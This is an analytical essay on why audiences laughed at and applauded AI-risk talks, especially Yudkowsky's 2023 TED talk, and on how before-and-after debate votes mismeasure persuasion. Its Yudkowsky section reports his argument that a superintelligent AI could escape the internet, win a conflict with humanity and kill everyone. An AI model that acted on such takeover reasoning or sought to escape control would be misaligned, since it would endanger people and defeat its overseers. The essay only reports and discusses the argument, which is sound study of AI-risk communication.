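His wording gave the audience few cues to applaud anyway. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, expressing gratitude was by far the strongest predictor of applause, and Harris thanked nobody until his last sentence. Rhetorical questions, which he asked repeatedly, were associated with slightly less applause.

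The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a laugh with similar material in his 2015 TED talk on advanced AI. The subtitles in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* mark the first laugh 25 seconds in, after Bostrom said that some people think of his subject as science fiction and proposed a look at "the modern human condition". He went on, "This is the normal way for things to be", so he was presumably showing a picture that didn't look normal. As with Harris's chicken, the joke was on human beings and depended on something the transcript doesn't include.

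In his talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described human tasks as a landscape and AI's abilities as a rising sea. The subtitles on Amara mark laughter after his joking advice to "avoid careers at the waterfront", meaning the jobs AI was about to take over. These two examples aren't enough to establish a pattern for talks on AI risk, but they suggest that Harris wasn't unusual in making an audience laugh while making a serious point.

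### Does the laughter prove Harris right?

Harris began by predicting that most of his audience would find his subject "kind of cool" when they ought to be scared, and he told them that this response should worry them. If he had convinced them that their grandchildren would probably face a global famine, they wouldn't be thinking, "I like this TED Talk." Famine isn't fun, he said, but "death by science fiction" is. He thought people were failing to summon an appropriate emotional response to AI, and he admitted that he couldn't either.

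The audience's seven laughs are a very weak test of Harris's prediction that people would enjoy themselves, because he wrote jokes to amuse them. The laughter shows that the jokes worked, but a listener who was thoroughly frightened by the ants could still have laughed at the chicken three minutes later.

The argument is weaker still because TED audiences laugh several times in an average talk, whatever the subject. Scotto di Carlo (2014), in *Humour in popularization*, examined humour in three TED talks as part of how speakers bring knowledge to the public. If the format encourages jokes, then some of the laughter at Harris's talk reflects what people expect from TED rather than how they feel about extinction.

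The quiet after the warnings doesn't refute Harris either, because he was describing fascination, which can be silent. People can enjoy a horror film without making a sound. The imaginary listener in his famine example thinks "Interesting", which a recording wouldn't capture.

Late in the talk Harris repeated his complaint and illustrated it with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in fifty years and that people should get ready. Harris remarked that people would feel "a little more urgency than we do". This is a dry joke about complacency, but the transcript marks no laugh. The pause after it lasted two seconds, as long as the one after the first chicken. The remark may have made people uncomfortable, or it may not have been very funny. The silence doesn't show whether he was right that they were complacent.

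A proper test of Harris's claim would compare a talk on famine with a talk on AI. Researchers could put the same number of equally good jokes into each, then ask both audiences how worried they were and whether they had enjoyed themselves. If people found the talks equally convincing but enjoyed the one about AI more, Harris's claim would look much stronger. Counting laughs wouldn't be enough, since a joke about famine might fail because it was in bad taste rather than because the audience was afraid.

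The jokes are better evidence about Harris than about his audience. He believed the danger was terrifying and likely, yet he joked about Justin Bieber and Burning Man, which fits his admission that he couldn't feel an appropriate emotional response. But he may have joked simply to keep people listening to bad news.

*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) is a summary of the argument written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It opens with the missing emotional response and goes on to the ants, the arms race and the god, but it leaves out all the jokes and does not mention that the audience laughed.

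## Why did Yudkowsky's audience laugh, and then stand, in 2023?

Yudkowsky spoke without slides and at very short notice at TED's conference in Vancouver in April 2023. He told the audience that he had only heard on the Friday that he needed to be there, and the conference began on Monday 17 April. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) calls him "a very late add" to the programme. VC Cafe (2023), the blog of a venture investor who attended, reports that he was invited a week before the conference and read the talk from his phone.

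Yudkowsky spoke in a session about AI that had six talks, as Marcus (2024) recalls in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, opened the session by demonstrating new features of ChatGPT. The computer scientist Yejin Choi and Gary Marcus himself, a well-known critic of the AI industry, then described the technology's faults and dangers. Yudkowsky's warning was much more extreme than theirs.

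Yudkowsky began by saying that he had more or less founded his field two decades earlier and considered himself to have failed. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and that at some point a company will build one smarter than humanity. He guessed this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thought people could solve the problem with unlimited time and attempts, but that they had to succeed the first time because a serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

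Yudkowsky couldn't say how an AI would win a conflict with humanity. He compared this to a game against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, where he could predict the winner without being able to predict the program's moves. If people tried to build superintelligence now, he said, "we are all going to die". Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, quotes the prediction without the "if", which makes it sound a little more absolute, although Yudkowsky said soon afterwards that he did expect everyone to die.

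He proposed an international ban on large AI training runs. Countries would have to be willing to destroy an unmonitored datacentre in a country outside the agreement, even at the risk of a shooting conflict. He didn't expect governments to agree to this. He finished by saying that people outside the technology industry seemed to grasp the danger faster than people inside it, and that perhaps humanity would wake up one morning and decide to live.

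Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asked Yudkowsky four questions: how an AI could get from the internet to controlling physical resources, why that was likely, why an AI would want to do it, and whether Yudkowsky thought anything was justifiable to prevent it. Yudkowsky answered the last question by saying that he had not proposed violence by individuals, and that it wouldn't work anyway.

### Three releases of one talk

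People who disagree about the laughter may not have watched the same video. TED first put a live recording on its conference website, behind a paywall. A YouTube channel called TEDxKanke, run by a group in India, then published the talk early, probably by accident. bayesed (2023), in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, shared that upload on 7 May on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The video later became private, though a copy remained online elsewhere. TED released the official version in July under the title *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*

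Some viewers of the early upload took it for a talk at a local TEDx event, and one thought it was perhaps the worst TEDx talk they had seen. Another worked out from the conference programme that it was not from a local TEDx event, and remarked that the audience looked more like people from British Columbia than from Jharkhand, the Indian state where Kanke is.

TED lists the official version at 10 minutes and 32 seconds. The conversation with Anderson starts at about 5:42 and takes up nearly half of it, so a viewer who remembers laughter "in the talk" may be thinking of that conversation.

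TED's editors could also have shortened a pause or changed the volume of the audience between versions. Press quotations are too loose to reveal such edits. Cool Hunting has Yudkowsky calling for more "gravitas", where transcripts of the video have "seriousness". Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) has "I suspect" where the transcripts have "I expect". These differences seem to come from reporters' hurried notes.

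### The laugh that viewers can place

After the official release, a LessWrong user posted a transcript of the questions, based on YouTube's captions, that describes one laugh. Anderson suggested that Yudkowsky really expected AIs to devise something more devious than any scenario he could describe, and asked how that was a likely pathway. Yudkowsky replied, "Which part? That they're smarter than I am? Absolutely." He then pulled a stupid face and looked upward, and the audience laughed.

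Yudkowsky invited the laugh. He answered the least controversial part of the question as though it were the difficult part, and made himself the butt of the joke. Without the note about his face, a reader of the transcript might think that people had laughed at the idea of AI becoming smarter than humans. They may have found that idea a little silly too, but his face is enough to explain the laugh. Anderson plainly took the answer as a joke that dodged his question, because he said "No, not that they're smarter" and asked again.

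The laughter during the first six minutes is harder to place. The Whisper transcripts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum don't mark it, and LessWrong viewers who mentioned hearing it generally didn't say which lines it followed. Yudkowsky's wording shows where he could easily have gotten a laugh, and also why knowing where the laughter came might not explain much. This table gives examples of that wording, but a line's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone laughed at it.

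| Line | Why it could sound funny | Why it could make people uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| "So fast that I was suddenly told on Friday…" | He asks how fast AI is moving and answers with his own travel plans | The organisers apparently thought the matter was urgent |
| "I consider myself to have failed." | It is a flat anticlimax after he describes founding a field | He means it, and the failure could kill everyone |
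| "ha-ha, whoops, that sure didn't work" | He imitates a careless engineer | The engineer's mistake is fatal |
| "…because everyone is already dead" | It is a blunt end to a sentence about learning from mistakes | It is a literal prediction |
| "Thank you for coming to my brief TED talk." | People on the internet end rants with nearly the same words | It follows a plea for humanity to survive |

### Why did people laugh?

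LessWrong users offered four main explanations. These users were unusual viewers because many already knew Yudkowsky's arguments and took the danger seriously. Laughter at his warnings was likely to seem wrong to them, though it might not to a newcomer.

After the early upload in May, people attributed the laughter to discomfort. One viewer heard "occasional nervous titters" and thought of Max Frisch's play *The Fire Raisers*, in which a man gives lodging to arsonists and refuses to see what they are doing. The viewer also mentioned *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who dismiss a warning that a comet will hit the Earth. Another viewer described the laughter as uncomfortable.

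If discomfort caused the laughs, they should be thin and scattered, start raggedly and follow grim statements that contain no joke. The word "titters" fits that sound, but "nervous" is an interpretation, and a viewer who finds the subject frightening may easily hear fear in other people's laughter. Some independent evidence of the mood in the hall comes from MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, which describes an audience of almost two thousand as "a little anxious" about AI, and from Leberecht, who was there and writes of Yudkowsky addressing "astonished faces". An anxious audience can still laugh at a joke because it is funny, so the mood alone doesn't show why people laughed.

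A different viewer, commenting after the official release, thought the laughter was ordinary. This viewer wrote that it came at moments a speaker in a normal TED talk would have presented as jokes, but that Yudkowsky had prepared in a hurry and left no pauses for laughter. Another commenter agreed that he was clearly being humorous at a few points. If they are right, the laughs should follow lines like those in the table and stop quickly when he carries on speaking.

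That would sound much like nervous laughter. A speaker who reads from a phone may not look up at the end of a joke, and a deadpan speaker doesn't smile. Some listeners recognise the joke and laugh, while others are still deciding whether it was one when the speaker starts the next sentence. The laugh is short and ragged, and comes from only part of the room. Much of the uninvited applause that Bull and Wells studied also occurred when the speaker's wording cued the audience but the delivery didn't.

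The tone of a laugh therefore can't show which of these two explanations is right. Its position in the talk can, but only where a line is grim or funny but not both. "I consider myself to have failed" is both, so laughter there would fit either explanation, and quite possibly each would be right about different people in the audience.

The third explanation was that the audience was disoriented. One viewer asked whether people might laugh in disbelief when they feel so distant from a speaker that the whole situation seems funny. The laughs reminded this viewer of a recording of *This Is Water*, a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. If so, people should laugh most at whatever is strangest or hardest to follow, perhaps in the middle of a technical passage.

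The questions after the talk provide some evidence against disorientation as the cause of the laughter. In his first answer, Yudkowsky discussed viruses that make people easier to persuade, synthetic cyborgs, and artificial blood cells that store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels. Few people in the hall had probably heard much of this before, yet the LessWrong transcript records no laughter there. The only laugh it records comes shortly afterwards, at the stupid face. This evidence is weak because the user who posted the transcript may not have noted every laugh.

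Another viewer replied that the gap was in background knowledge, not intelligence. Yudkowsky was used to audiences who knew his work, and he skipped steps that newcomers needed. Anderson's first question supports this, since he was still asking how an AI could escape from the internet. But missing a step may only make listeners doubtful, and doubtful listeners are usually quiet, so this may not explain the laughter.

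The last explanation was that people laugh at an idea that is too worrying to ignore but that they don't intend to act on. Laughing lets them treat it as ridiculous and feel safe again. If so, they would laugh at the same grim moments as people who were just uncomfortable, though perhaps more dismissively. Unlike those people, they would then go home and change nothing, which no recording of the talk could show. It would also be hard to distinguish them from people who laughed at a joke and went home unpersuaded.

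The same viewer saw the laughter as the second stage of a familiar story in which opponents first ignore an idea, then laugh at it, then fight it. The viewer thought AI companies had ignored Yudkowsky, were now laughing at him and would soon try to silence him. However, most people in the hall didn't run AI companies, and audiences also laugh at ideas that turn out to be wrong.

The evidence best supports the explanation that the audience was laughing at jokes. The one laugh that viewers can match to a specific moment followed an obvious joke, and the talk contains several more lines in the same dry style. Some of the laughter could still have been nervous. Leberecht put the audience at 1,800, so if only one person in twenty laughed nervously, that would be 90 people, enough to be clearly audible while everyone else sat in silence.

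Yudkowsky complained that some leaders of AI efforts, whom he didn't name, accepted that superintelligence could be fatal to everyone, yet had been "joking about it" for ten years. He was criticising people who were building the technology and whose jokes suggested that they understood the danger but weren't taking it seriously. It would be unfair to apply his complaint to an audience that had just heard the argument, especially since he had said "ha-ha, whoops" about a minute earlier. The complaint does show that he didn't intend his own humour as a sign that people could relax.

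### Why did people stand?

The LessWrong transcript marks applause directly after Yudkowsky thanked people for coming to his talk and before Anderson's first question. Viewers of the early upload described an enthusiastic standing ovation, and a later viewer wrote that most people applauded and many stood. None gave a count. One viewer found the enthusiasm disturbing after such a dire warning, while another found it hopeful.

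The laughter and the ovation are compatible. The people who laughed may not have been the ones who stood, and someone who laughed at a dry remark in the second minute could easily have been standing by the sixth.

TED audiences don't seem to stand for every speaker, so custom alone probably doesn't explain why they stood for Yudkowsky. Cool Hunting reported that only "a handful" of people stood for Brockman, who headlined the same morning session and gave an impressive live demonstration.

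The comparison is inexact because one observer reported on Brockman's talk from the conference, while the others watched Yudkowsky on video. A camera pointed at one block of seats can make a few dozen people look like a whole hall. Brockman also spoke first, before the audience had settled in. Even so, the difference between "a handful" and "many" is large enough that the audience is unlikely to have stood purely out of habit.

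Respect for Yudkowsky's sincerity explains more of the audience's reaction. A LessWrong user suggested that the audience saw him as genuine because he showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and never seemed to be seeking status. He fitted the familiar role of a scientist warning of disaster, whom nobody expects to be a polished speaker. Another viewer thought people were applauding him for trying to save humanity.

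If they were right, people should stand for the speaker's courage or distress whether or not they accept the conclusion, and should respond most strongly after something personal. The end of the talk fits this. In his last few sentences, Yudkowsky said it wasn't his place to decide that humanity would choose to die and so not bother to warn anyone. He then offered the talk's only hopeful thought, and the applause came seconds later. But people would have applauded then anyway because he had finished, and the hopeful thought may have moved them more than his honesty did.

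Leberecht, who was in the hall, gives this explanation some support. He thought Yudkowsky seemed to be already grieving. He found the AI creators on the same stage not particularly trustworthy and their concern casual, perhaps because of their commercial interests. Leberecht doesn't say whether he stood, but the LessWrong user had the same contrast between grief and salesmanship in mind.

One LessWrong user thought Yudkowsky came across as hysterical and that this made it easier for people to reject an unwelcome message. Several others wanted a different spokesman. The ovation suggests that many people in the room were more forgiving than these viewers feared.

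Sincerity and custom may also have worked together. *Possibility (TED Reflections)*, a Be-Cause blog post that an attendee began on the flight home, praises one speaker after another for being vulnerable or personal. When a speaker struggled on stage, another speaker jumped up and hugged her. An audience like that may be unusually willing to stand for someone who is visibly upset, though it doesn't stand for everybody. At a conference of AI engineers, the same six-minute talk might have received only polite applause.

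The remaining explanation is that people stood because they agreed. If most of the audience had accepted that AI was likely to kill everyone, they should have sounded very worried during the rest of the week. Axios reports that most of the TED audience raised their hands when asked whether they were excited by AI, and most also did when asked whether they were scared, so at least some people must have raised their hands both times. Axios doesn't say whether this happened before or after Yudkowsky spoke, so it can't show any effect of the talk. Being scared of AI is compatible with agreeing with him, but being excited by it is harder to reconcile with expecting it to kill everyone.

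The day after Yudkowsky told the conference audience that AI would probably kill them, Leberecht attended a private dinner about AI with around 150 guests. The host asked who was "only concerned", and one person raised his hand. When the host asked who was "only excited", half the room did. Leberecht doesn't say how many of the guests had heard Yudkowsky, and some may have been reluctant to look gloomy to investors and friends. But roughly 75 people were willing to say in front of the other guests that they had no worries about AI.

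Someone could welcome the talk without accepting it, as the Be-Cause author did. He was "encouraged" that TED had given the critics space and time, and he listed Yudkowsky among the speakers that anyone wanting to understand the risks should hear. Still, he came away slightly more optimistic than fearful. His own view of AI was closest to that of Sal Khan, who had come to demonstrate a chatbot tutor for schoolchildren.

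## What does a before-and-after debate vote measure?

Yudkowsky's audience could stand up without agreeing with him, and nobody asked whether they agreed. The organisers of an Oxford-style debate do ask, by holding a vote before and after it. The change between the two votes is a poor measure of how many people the speakers persuaded, partly because the side that starts with less support has more people to win over.

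Most of the evidence comes from Intelligence Squared US, a New York series now called Open to Debate. Its live audiences vote for the motion, against it or undecided before and after each debate. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues report in *Winning on the Merits* (2017) that audiences learn both results only at the end. The side whose share of the vote rises by more percentage points wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

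A side can win the vote even if it finishes with less support than its opponent. *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes* (Paxton and Dale, 2014) lists a debate on whether obesity is the government's business. Support for the motion was 55% both before and after the debate, while opposition rose from 19% to 35%, and the opponents won.

Counting the change in votes is meant to judge the debaters instead of the crowd. In *Winning a Debate*, Dylan Potter O'Connell instead gave the win to whichever side had more votes at the end of each of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, and found that this mostly rewarded the side the audience had agreed with on arrival.

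### Net swing and gross switching

Net swing is the change in one side's share of the vote between the two ballots, in percentage points. Gross switching is the share of individuals who changed their vote in either direction. The two can be very different, as in these imaginary halls of 100 people each:

| Vote before and after | Hall A | Hall B |
|---|---|---|
| For, then for | 40 | 20 |
| For, then against | 0 | 20 |
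| Against, then for | 10 | 30 |
| Against, then against | 50 | 30 |
| **Net swing to "for"** | **10 points** | **10 points** |
| **Gross switching** | **10%** | **50%** |

If the same people vote before and after a debate, a ten-point swing means that at least 10% of them changed their vote, but the totals don't show how many more did. Suppose the organisers of two debates, each with an audience of 100, both announce that support rose from 40% to 50%. In the first hall, ten people changed their minds, all in the same direction. In the second, fifty people did, and most of the changes cancelled out.

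Real audiences can closely resemble Hall B. Since 2012, Intelligence Squared has also published how many people moved between each pair of answers, and Potter O'Connell gives the figures for a June 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. Support for the motion only fell from 57% to 56%, but 26% of its initial supporters switched to opposing it, 44% of its initial opponents switched to supporting it, and most of the undecided voters picked a side. Including the few who moved to "undecided", about 43% of voters changed their answer.

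A debate can change people's minds and still produce a net swing of zero. In November 2018, the Munk Debates held a debate on whether the future of Western politics was populist, and the audience voted 28% for and 72% against both before and after. The organisers first announced the wrong numbers because they read out how many people had said at the start that they were open to changing their minds. They corrected the error in *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018), which declared a draw and added that opinion in the hall "was not swayed". That may be true, but the totals would also have stayed the same if 14% of the audience had switched from for to against and another 14% had switched the other way.

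### Why the less popular side has an advantage

Suppose that a share *p* of the audience supports the motion and everyone else opposes it. The two sides then argue equally well, in the sense that each persuades the same share *s* of the people who disagreed with it. The motion keeps *p*(1 − *s*) of its supporters and gains *s*(1 − *p*) from its opponents, so

new support = *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*)

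Support falls when *p* is more than half, because 1 − 2*p* is then negative, and rises when *p* is less than half. It stays the same only if the audience began evenly split.

If 80 people in an audience of 100 support the motion and a tenth of each side switches, eight supporters leave and two opponents join, so support drops to 74%. The opponents win by a swing of six points, though they were no more persuasive than the other side. If a quarter of each side switches, support drops to 65%, and the 15-point swing looks like a decisive win. To avoid losing ground, the popular side has to persuade four times as large a share of its opponents as it loses of its own supporters.

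In the safe-spaces debate, the side for the motion won over 44% of the people who had opposed it and lost 26% of those who had supported it. It also attracted more of the undecided (39%, against 33% for the other side). It still lost because it had started with far more supporters than opponents, so the people who left outnumbered the opponents it won over.

A side that starts with no support can't lose any. The economist Bryan Caplan made this point on Econlib (2020) after a debate on immigration, and he called the usual voting method "deeply flawed" even though he had won.

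When 90 people in a hall of 100 already support a position, its side has only ten opponents to convince. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog by the economist Robin Hanson, argued that the less popular side's advantage isn't unfair, because a position that deserves 90% support should convince nine people for every one the other side convinces. To do that in this hall, the popular side would have to convert nine of its ten opponents while losing only one of its own 90 supporters, which would be hard in one evening.

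Under the formula, a series of evenly matched debates moves the same audience towards an even split, whether or not the motion is true. If a tenth of each camp switches sides every time, 80% support falls to 74%, then about 69%, then about 65%. Another commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that an organiser could use a series of such debates to lead people gradually away from the truth.

All of this assumes that both camps are equally easy to persuade, which may not be true at the Soho Forum, another New York series that scores debates by the change in votes. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, counted 21 debates in which a libertarian position faced a non-libertarian one and one side won. The libertarian side won 16. A commenter on Caplan's post thought that the forum's audience probably leaned libertarian and that its pro-immigration members held their view more firmly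 than the others did. If so, a popular side can keep winning because its supporters don't change their minds. Mart doesn't give the starting votes, so it isn't clear how often the libertarian side started ahead.

### One result, several numbers

In November 2022 the Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that people should distrust the mainstream media. The journalist Matt Taibbi and the author Douglas Murray argued for the motion, and the writers Malcolm Gladwell and Michelle Goldberg argued against it. Audience support for the motion rose from 48% before the debate to 67% afterward, and opposition fell from 52% to 33%. *Mainstream Media Debate* (Munk Debates, 2022) gives the swing as 19%, while *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* (Taibbi, 2022) gives it as 39%.

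| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the winners' share | 67 − 48 | 19 points |
| Change in the winners' lead | From 4 points behind to 34 ahead | 38 points |
| Growth of the winners' share | 19 ÷ 48 | 39.6% |

Taibbi doesn't explain his number. It could be the change in the lead, which might reach 39 if the organisers had rounded the percentages, or the growth figure with the decimal cut off. Either method makes the result look about twice as big. The change in the lead counts every convert twice, once for leaving one side and once for joining the other. Dividing by the starting share makes the same gain look bigger for a side that started with less support. A rise from 5% to 10% would become a 100% swing, although only one person in twenty had moved.

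The problem gets worse when someone measures two debates differently and then compares them. Hot Air's *The Munk Debate* (2022) said an earlier debate, on political correctness, produced a shift of 6%. That was the rise in the winners' share of the vote, while their lead grew from 28 points to 40. The article then used a different method to report a shift of 39% in the media debate. A reader would think the media debate had moved six times as many people, but measured the same way, the shifts were 6 and 19 points, a ratio of about three. The media debate still had the largest gain of any Munk Debate, according to The Varsity (2022), a student newspaper.

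Undecided voters add still more ways to count a swing. In October 2013 Caplan argued for the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" at Intelligence Squared, and lost. The audience was 46% for, 21% against and 33% undecided before the debate, and 42%, 49% and 9% after it. On Econlib (2013) he reported that his side had lost 4 points and the other side had gained 28, "for a net difference of 32 percentage-points". Among people who had picked a side, support for the motion fell from 69% to 46%. The loss can therefore be correctly reported as 4, 28, 32 or about 23 points, depending on the method. A swing is hard to interpret without the full results of both votes.

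### What happened at Intelligence Squared

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016), Drutman looked at 119 debates, counting only voters who had picked a side, and found that the vote moved an average of 10.3 points towards the winner. In 30% of the 108 debates that Zhang and colleagues studied, the two sides' changes in support differed by less than ten points, so a modest number of unusual votes might have reversed some of the results.

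Science and technology motions moved audiences the most, with a median shift of 15.3 points, compared with 7.6 for politics. Drutman thinks people know less about these subjects and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. A motion on AI would probably belong in this group, so a large swing would be less surprising than the same swing on tax.

Drutman also found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. The pattern was strongest for science and technology and much weaker for politics and economics. This roughly matches the formula's expected change of *s*(1 − 2*p*), under which a popular side should lose more ground on subjects where more people are willing to switch. Drutman took this to mean that an audience's initial consensus is "often illusory", but the popular side can lose ground even when the consensus is real.

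Hanson had noticed the same thing years earlier, after a debate with Caplan in which Caplan's position began as the strong favourite and ended as a weaker one. For *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, he compiled the results of 27 Intelligence Squared debates and found that the initially less popular side almost always gained a lot. He guessed that a view seems more plausible to people when they hear it given half the time in a long, prominent argument. He advised people on the popular side not to debate unless refusing would look bad.

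Undecided voters could produce much of this pattern without anyone abandoning a view. If 20 people start out for a motion, 50 against and 30 undecided, and the undecided split evenly, the final vote is 35 to 65. Support among people with an opinion has risen from 29% to 35%, though nobody switched sides. One of Hanson's commenters observed that the undecided share fell in nearly all his debates, and that the less popular side's gains looked bigger than the favourite's losses.

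Potter O'Connell's data follow individual voters, which allows a better test. Among the 88 debates, he found six in which one side won over larger shares of both the undecided and its opponents but lost under the official rule. In all six, the official winner had started as the less popular side. In one of them, an October 2013 debate on breaking up the big banks, 46% of the audience began undecided. Support rose by 13 points and opposition by 20, so the contest was mainly over people who hadn't chosen yet.

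The "for" side lost six of the seven debates in which it started with at least 60% of the vote. Potter O'Connell also found that its share changed significantly less favourably in the 11 debates where it started with 55% or more than in all the others (p = 0.0042). He is rightly cautious about this result because he chose the dividing line after looking at the data, and he saw no such pattern when the "against" side started far ahead. Most positions started with between 20% and 50% support, and the official rule seemed reasonably fair to him in that range.

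His alternative, which compares the share of people each side persuaded, has the opposite fault. Under it, sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won. If only a few people oppose a motion, converting three or four of them produces a high percentage.

Despite these problems, the winners seem to have made somewhat better arguments. Wang and colleagues studied 118 of the debates and sorted what the speakers said into subtopics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty. Raters who didn't know the results judged that the winners used strong subtopics more often than the losers (44.4% against 30.1%). A model that combined the strength of the subtopics with the speakers' style correctly predicted the winner 74% of the time, compared with 66% for a model that used only style and other features of the language.

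Looks may matter too. Paxton and Dale asked students to rate photographs of the debaters in 48 debates. More attractive "for" teams were more likely to win, but more attractive "against" teams were less likely to. It is hard to see why good looks should help only one side. The analysis used more than 6,000 speaking turns, but these came from only 48 debates, each with one result, so the effect is less certain than its statistics suggest.

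### Is the first vote honest?

The economist Alex Tabarrok thought that too many people were claiming to be undecided. In *Debating Economics* (2009), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he started from the idea that new information shouldn't move people in a predictable direction. Someone who knows that a debate will leave them less sure of their view should be less sure already. If the debaters are evenly matched on average, an audience that arrives split 30% to 70% should, on average, leave with the same split, but the less popular side kept gaining.

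Tabarrok rejected the explanation in the formula, that the same proportion of each camp changes its mind even though the camps differ in size. He argued that opinion in the wider world doesn't drift towards an even split, since people agree, for example, that the moon isn't made of blue cheese. This isn't a very good reason, because the blue cheese claim doesn't get equal time in a 90-minute debate, and one evening may affect people differently from years of ordinary discussion.

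Tabarrok's case against the undecided voters is stronger. At one debate, 30% of the audience said they were undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex. He concluded that they were lying, because he doubted that so many adults had formed no view on this in the previous ten years, and doubted even more that most of them happened to form one that night.

"Lying" may be too harsh a word for ticking "undecided" while holding an opinion. One of Hanson's commenters suggested that people follow a social convention of not taking sides until they have heard the arguments, as a juror might. Someone who leans one way without being sure also has no better box to tick. In the count, anyone who ticks "undecided" and then votes for the opinion they arrived with looks like a convert. If people with unpopular views are more inclined to hide them at first, as the commenter also suggested, the less popular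 side will appear to gain even if nobody has changed their mind.

Caplan complained that many people who first voted for the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" only meant that they liked immigration more than most Americans do. They wanted changes such as an amnesty for people already in the country or more visas for engineers. During the debate, he thought, they learned that the motion meant open borders for everybody, and they voted again on that. In his account on Econlib, the debate convinced them only to "vote literally rather than metaphorically".

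His best evidence was his own teammate, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, who had already argued in a book against giving a visa to every foreign science graduate. After the debate, Wadhwa wrote that he had reservations about "importing poverty". If one of the two people defending the motion didn't believe it literally, some of the audience probably didn't either.

Readers reasonably objected that Caplan's side had lost only 4 points, so few supporters could have left unless others replaced them. The undecided share had dropped by 24 points, which could account for most of the opponents' 28-point gain. Another reader replied that the undecided might also have misread the motion, and would have opposed it from the start if they had understood it. But the organisers had said on stage that the wording was "pretty extreme", which should have warned people to take it literally.

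Another reader thought Caplan should have been delighted. If his careful instructions had produced a first vote of 10% for, 60% against and 30% undecided, the same final result of 42% would have looked like a big win.

Caplan offered to bet on his explanation. In any future debate of this kind, the moderator would tell the audience before both votes to support the motion only if they favoured ending every restriction on workers of all skill levels from all countries. He predicted that he would then gain more votes than his opponents. This would be a fair test, and it would also work for other motions that people can read strictly or loosely, including the 2023 Munk motion on whether AI poses an "existential threat".

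### People who leave, and people who cheat

The two votes may not come from the same people. Suppose 60 people support a motion and 40 oppose it, and ten of the supporters leave before the second vote. Support falls from 60% to about 56%, although nobody has changed their mind. The Soho Forum avoids this by counting only people who vote both times. Its director, Gene Epstein, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the voting app fairly often has to reject someone who voted only once. The before and after figures then describe the same group, though the people who stay may still differ from those who leave.

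Matching each person's two votes doesn't help if the first one is false. Someone who opposes a motion can vote for it at the start and against it at the end, and be counted as a convert. A reader of Caplan's blog described this trick in 2013. Before a Soho Forum debate one 8 December, the side opposing the motion posted a Substack note urging people to use it. That side won by 2.43 percentage points.

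In an audience of 400, five false converts could create a margin of 2.5 points, because each one adds a vote to one side's gain and another to the other side's loss. Epstein had no evidence that the note made a difference. Few people had read it, and he believes that cheats on the two sides usually cancel each other out, though in this case the public appeal came from only one side. The forum labelled the result "open to question". Epstein treats any margin under 5% as a dead heat, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates had margins that small.

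Even an honest vote by people who stayed to the end records what they thought a few minutes after the closing statements. One of Hanson's commenters suspected that listeners at that point are confused rather than persuaded, and pick the side whose arguments they remember best. The commenter wanted organisers to ask again after a week or a month. In 2020, Caplan suspected that debaters win votes with points that the audience hasn't heard often and that immediately sound good, because familiar points have already affected the first vote and complicated ones are hard to follow. A later vote would help with this too, since it would give listeners time to think of a reply.

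### What organisers say the votes are for

Open to Debate uses its votes as evidence that debate works. It has stated that, on average, 32% of its audience "changed their mind from one side to the other". Open to Debate's *Debate Doesn’t Have to Be Divisive* applies the figure to everyone in the audience, but Robert Rosenkranz, who founded the series, applied a similar figure to people who had arrived with an opinion in Clearer Thinking's *Contempt-free public discourse* (2025). The two percentages would differ if many people arrived undecided.

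A gross switching rate of about 30% is believable alongside Drutman's average net shift of 10 points, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Open to Debate doesn't always distinguish between the two measures. In one debate on globalisation, opposition to the motion rose from 45% to 61%, and the organisation's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* interprets this as 16% of the audience changing their minds. If the same people voted both times, at least 16% changed their minds.

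Some organisers don't take the contest very seriously. Epstein calls the voting a way to add "a little extra drama" and thinks the real judges are the tens of thousands of people who watch or listen later. Open to Debate stopped declaring winners in July 2022. Its moderator, John Donvan, told WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'* that the series had tried having no vote and then returned to polling the audience before and after.

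Rosenkranz's main defence is that a debate can do people good without changing their vote. He often walked through the crowd afterwards asking how people had voted. Many had voted the same way twice, he told Drutman, but were surprised to find the other side's arguments "intellectually respectable". He counted that as a victory. People talking to the host at his own event have good reason to be polite, so these conversations are weak evidence of how often this happens. But he is surely right that it happens, and a ballot with three options can't detect it. One of Caplan's readers proposed asking people to give their confidence as a percentage instead. A drop from 95% to 60% would then show up as a large change, whereas the usual ballot would record the same vote twice.

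## Did the sceptics win the 2023 Munk Debate on AI?

The sceptics officially won. Support for the motion fell by three percentage points, and the Munk Debates give the win to the side that gains support. But the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the final figures come from ballots that an unknown number of people returned by email.

The debate took place on 22 June 2023 at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, which Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes as sold out. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, so listeners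 couldn't settle the question by trusting the more eminent side.

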